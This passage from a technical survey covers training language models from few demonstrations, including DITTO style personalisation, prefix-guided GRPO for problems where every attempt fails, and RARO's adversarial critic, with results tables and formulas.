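| SPIN, which also trains on comparisons with the model's own answers | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 with the seven texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral with the seven texts in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral without examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |

DITTO's lead over supervised fine-tuning averages 11.7 points. Its lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant for emails and blogs.

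GPT-4 tends to favour text like its own, so the team also asked 16 people to judge. Each person supplied four emails, usually by editing drafts from GPT-4, and then compared emails from the different methods for two new tasks, without knowing which method had written which. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, supervised fine-tuning 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the person's emails in its prompt 51.6%. GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had written and refined won 46.9%, although many participants were PhD students with experience of prompting. The team reports that DITTO's lead over every other method was significant. But only 32 of the 320 judgements compared DITTO directly with supervised fine-tuning, so the size of its lead over that method is uncertain.

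The first few texts improved DITTO's win rate the most. Compared with one text, two raised it by 5%, three by 11.9% and seven by 15.4%.

There is also some evidence that the examples select a style rather than teach the model how to write. The team gave the same examples to a version of Mistral that had not been trained to follow instructions. Whether the examples were in its prompt or used for fine-tuning, this model won only about 10% of its comparisons with DITTO. A few emails are not enough to teach a model both how to respond to a request and how one person would phrase the response.

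The adapted models also lost some general skills. A model might reply that it had no idea how to write code when asked for a program. The team avoided this by storing the adaptation in a small add-on to the network and switching the add-on off for other requests.

Four demonstrations worked better than 500 comparisons supplied by one of the researchers, for a reason similar to the one behind the failures in Montezuma's Revenge. The researcher was comparing pairs of texts from the unadapted model, and neither text in a pair sounded much like the researcher. Training the model on the four demonstrations before it produced the pairs made the comparisons more useful, but matching DITTO still required more than 500 of them.

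*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes DITTO as the state of the art and compares it with a new method, TICL. TICL changes the prompt rather than the model's weights, which avoids both the 15 minutes of training that DITTO needs for seven texts and the loss of other skills. DITTO outperformed prompting in tests with a 2023 version of GPT-4, but its lead may be much smaller with newer models.

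### When every attempt fails

For tasks with a checker, developers commonly train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. In a simple version of the method, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

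Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is $1 - 0.125 = 0.875$ and each wrong answer's is $-0.125$. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Language models often fail every attempt at a problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in a large maths collection, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench. After 146 training steps, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and its average reward was slightly lower than at step 16.

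When Qu and colleagues encouraged exploration by rewarding varied output, the model's text became increasingly random, but no more problems became solvable. The model also solved fewer hard problems when they added easier ones to its training than when it trained on the hard ones alone, because it kept improving on problems it could already do. By contrast, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that adding easier samples worked where several more elaborate methods never earned a reward.

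The choice of easier problems may explain part of this disagreement. In a small test that paired one hard problem with one easy one, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while an unrelated one slowed it considerably.

### Copying expert solutions

Another way to get a first success is to put an expert's worked solution into the group as if the model had written it. If the model's own seven answers all fail, the expert's solution has an advantage of 0.875, so the model can still learn from the group. LUFFY and ReLIFT, two methods from 2025, also use expert solutions as training targets.

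Expert solutions are hard for a model to learn from because it would almost never have written them itself. Qu and colleagues found that using such solutions in reinforcement learning made training unstable. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the solutions first. After many passes, the model memorised them and then explored too little. After only a few, it could no longer write reliably in either its own style or the expert's.

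These solutions are also shorter and less explicit than the long reasoning such models produce. People could write out every false start and correction, but Qu and colleagues call the cost prohibitive.

### Starting partway through a solution

A solution can instead supply a starting point, as a recording did in Salimans and Chen's backward starts for Montezuma's Revenge. Returning to an intermediate state is very easy with text, because the program only has to put the first part of the solution, called a prefix, into the prompt and ask the model to continue.

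Suppose a solution has $L$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$. If the prefix supplies a share $\rho$ of the steps, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - \big(1 - q^{(1-\rho)L}\big)^n$$

With ten steps, a probability of one half per step, and eight attempts, this gives:

| Share of the solution supplied | Success rate per attempt, $p$ | Chance of at least one success in eight | $p(1-p)$ |
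|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.001 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 22% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 25% | 90% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 50% | 99.6% | 0.25 |

Giving the model half of the solution makes a first success nearly 30 times as likely. Real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another, so the true curve is less regular. The last column gives the variance of the reward, a rough measure of how much the model can learn from a group of attempts. The variance is highest when half of the attempts succeed and falls again if the prefix reveals so much that nearly all of them do.

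POPE, the method of Qu and colleagues, prompts the model with a prefix of a reference solution, which may be human-written. It tests a few evenly spaced prefix lengths and uses the shortest from which the model, before training, succeeds at least once. If none works, it picks a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard training prompts include a prefix. The model trains only on its own continuation, not on reproducing the prefix.

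The team chose problems that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all of 128 attempts. A problem then counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right, and by this measure POPE solved about 10% more of the hard problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. On recent competition problems, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 48% for the untrained model to as much as 58%. That gain includes any improvement ordinary reinforcement learning would have made.

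Practice from the middle helps the model start from the beginning. Qu and colleagues suggest that this happens because these models often go back over earlier steps as they reason. While continuing from a prefix, the model revisits ideas it could have reached without the prefix, and learns how to finish from there. To test this, the team told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. The model then solved more problems with a prefix but did worse without one, as the explanation predicts.

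### Adjusting the prefix as the model improves

A prefix that is the right length at the start of training soon gives away too much. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, therefore adjusts the length every ten training steps to keep the success rate near 50%. From the last two lengths, $\rho_{\text{old}}$ and $\rho$, and their success rates, $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s$, the program estimates the next one:

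$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + (0.5 - s)\,\frac{\rho - \rho_{\text{old}}}{s - s_{\text{old}}}$$

If the success rate was 40% with a 60% prefix and 44% with a 64% prefix, the formula gives a next prefix of 70%. The program limits each change to 5 percentage points, so it would use 69%. Harder problems get up to 15 points more than this and easier ones up to 15 points less. Over the last fifth of training, the maximum prefix length shrinks to zero so that the model has to solve whole problems.

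The training set had about 6,800 hard maths problems. Another language model had written the solutions. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, with the same amount of computing for every trained version and no prefixes in the tests:

| Training | New problems of the same kind | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 57.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 63.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 33.1% | 64.7% |
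| Fixed prefixes (PrefixRL) | 36.2% | 65.4% |
| Prefixes that shrink on a fixed schedule (Prefix-RFT) | 36.8% | 67.4% |
| Prefixes adjusted to the success rate | 48.2% | 70.1% |

On new problems of the same kind, the adjusted prefixes beat supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO by 15.1 points. On MATH-500 the lead was 5.4 points, though each score is uncertain by up to 4 points. Smaller models gained more. Accuracy rose from 19.6% with GRPO alone to 41.8% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 54.9% to 64.1% for the model with 4 billion.

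Beliaev also reports that the model learned to solve about 17% of the problems it had originally failed in all 16 attempts. The model could probably already solve some of these occasionally. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it 16 times in a row, but only about a 0.1% chance of failing it the 128 times in a row that POPE required.

The equal budgets exclude the computing needed to choose the first prefix length and estimate each problem's difficulty. Beliaev is also an independent researcher working alone who has not released the training code, so others need to confirm the size of the gain.

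Both methods need only one solution per problem, but they train on hundreds or thousands of problems, so they need more than a handful of solutions in total. They also need a reliable checker, so they would not help with a poem or a personal email.

### Learning a reward from expert answers

When no checker is available, a model can act as a critic that tries to tell the expert's answers from the learner's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses this form of adversarial imitation to train models that reason before they answer. Its method, RARO, uses the same language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic then receives this answer and an expert's, in either order, and picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

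In the maths experiments, the critic earned 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a mistake. With a 70% chance of being right, it earns 0.7 on average by picking an answer, so it should pick, but at 52% it should declare a tie. The policy earned 1 when the critic picked its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

The tie option solves part of the problem that arises when a learner catches up with its demonstrator. A critic forced to choose between two equally good answers would guess, and the policy would train on random rewards. A tie gives both answers the same reward. For poems, however, the critic earned only 0.5 for a tie, which is never more than its best guess would earn on average. This may be one reason training was less steady on poems.

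Half of the critic's training pairs use the policy's past answers. Without those answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had stopped detecting, and the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of general maths problems, fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models. Besides DeepMath, they used Countdown, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and poetry. The percentages for poems show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one:

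| Task | Parameters | Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | about 131,000 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | about 103,000 | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 3 billion | about 103,000 | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | about 103,000 | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
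| Poems | 1.5 billion | about 40,000 | 2.3% | 7.8% | none exists |
| Poems | 3 billion | about 40,000 | 2.3% | 17.2% | none exists |
| Poems | 7 billion | about 40,000 | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

RARO learned from tens of thousands of demonstrations. At one poem a day, a poet would need about 110 years to write 40,000. GPT-5 produced the Countdown solutions, and the DeepMath demonstrations contained only final answers because the team discarded the worked reasoning. The results don't show what RARO could learn from as few as the seven texts that DITTO used.

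The maths results are also a weaker test of learning without a checker than they seem, because the critic can use the expert's answer much like an answer key. If the policy's final answer matches the expert's, the critic can call a tie without solving the problem. Poems have no answer key, so RARO's 19.1-point gain over supervised fine-tuning on poems is more relevant to undefined rewards. However, GPT-5 was the only judge of the 256 poems in that test.

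Cai and colleagues also tried DPO with the expert's answer always preferred to the model's, which is close to DITTO's main comparison. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9%, below both its score with supervised fine-tuning and the 44.2% it had scored before any training. Even a hundred thousand labels that help a model imitate a writing style may do little for its reasoning.

A critic can also learn to recognise the expert's style and ignore whether the reasoning is right, much as the discriminator in the robot experiments of Żołna and colleagues memorised the positions of irrelevant blocks. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes style a less reliable cue by including work from both the model and the expert among the good and bad examples. The model's reasoning counts as good if its final answer agrees with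 the expert's, and the bad examples include expert solutions into which the program has inserted errors. The critic gives each token a reward, which can show where a solution went wrong. Because the method compares final answers, it suits problems with one right answer better than open-ended writing.
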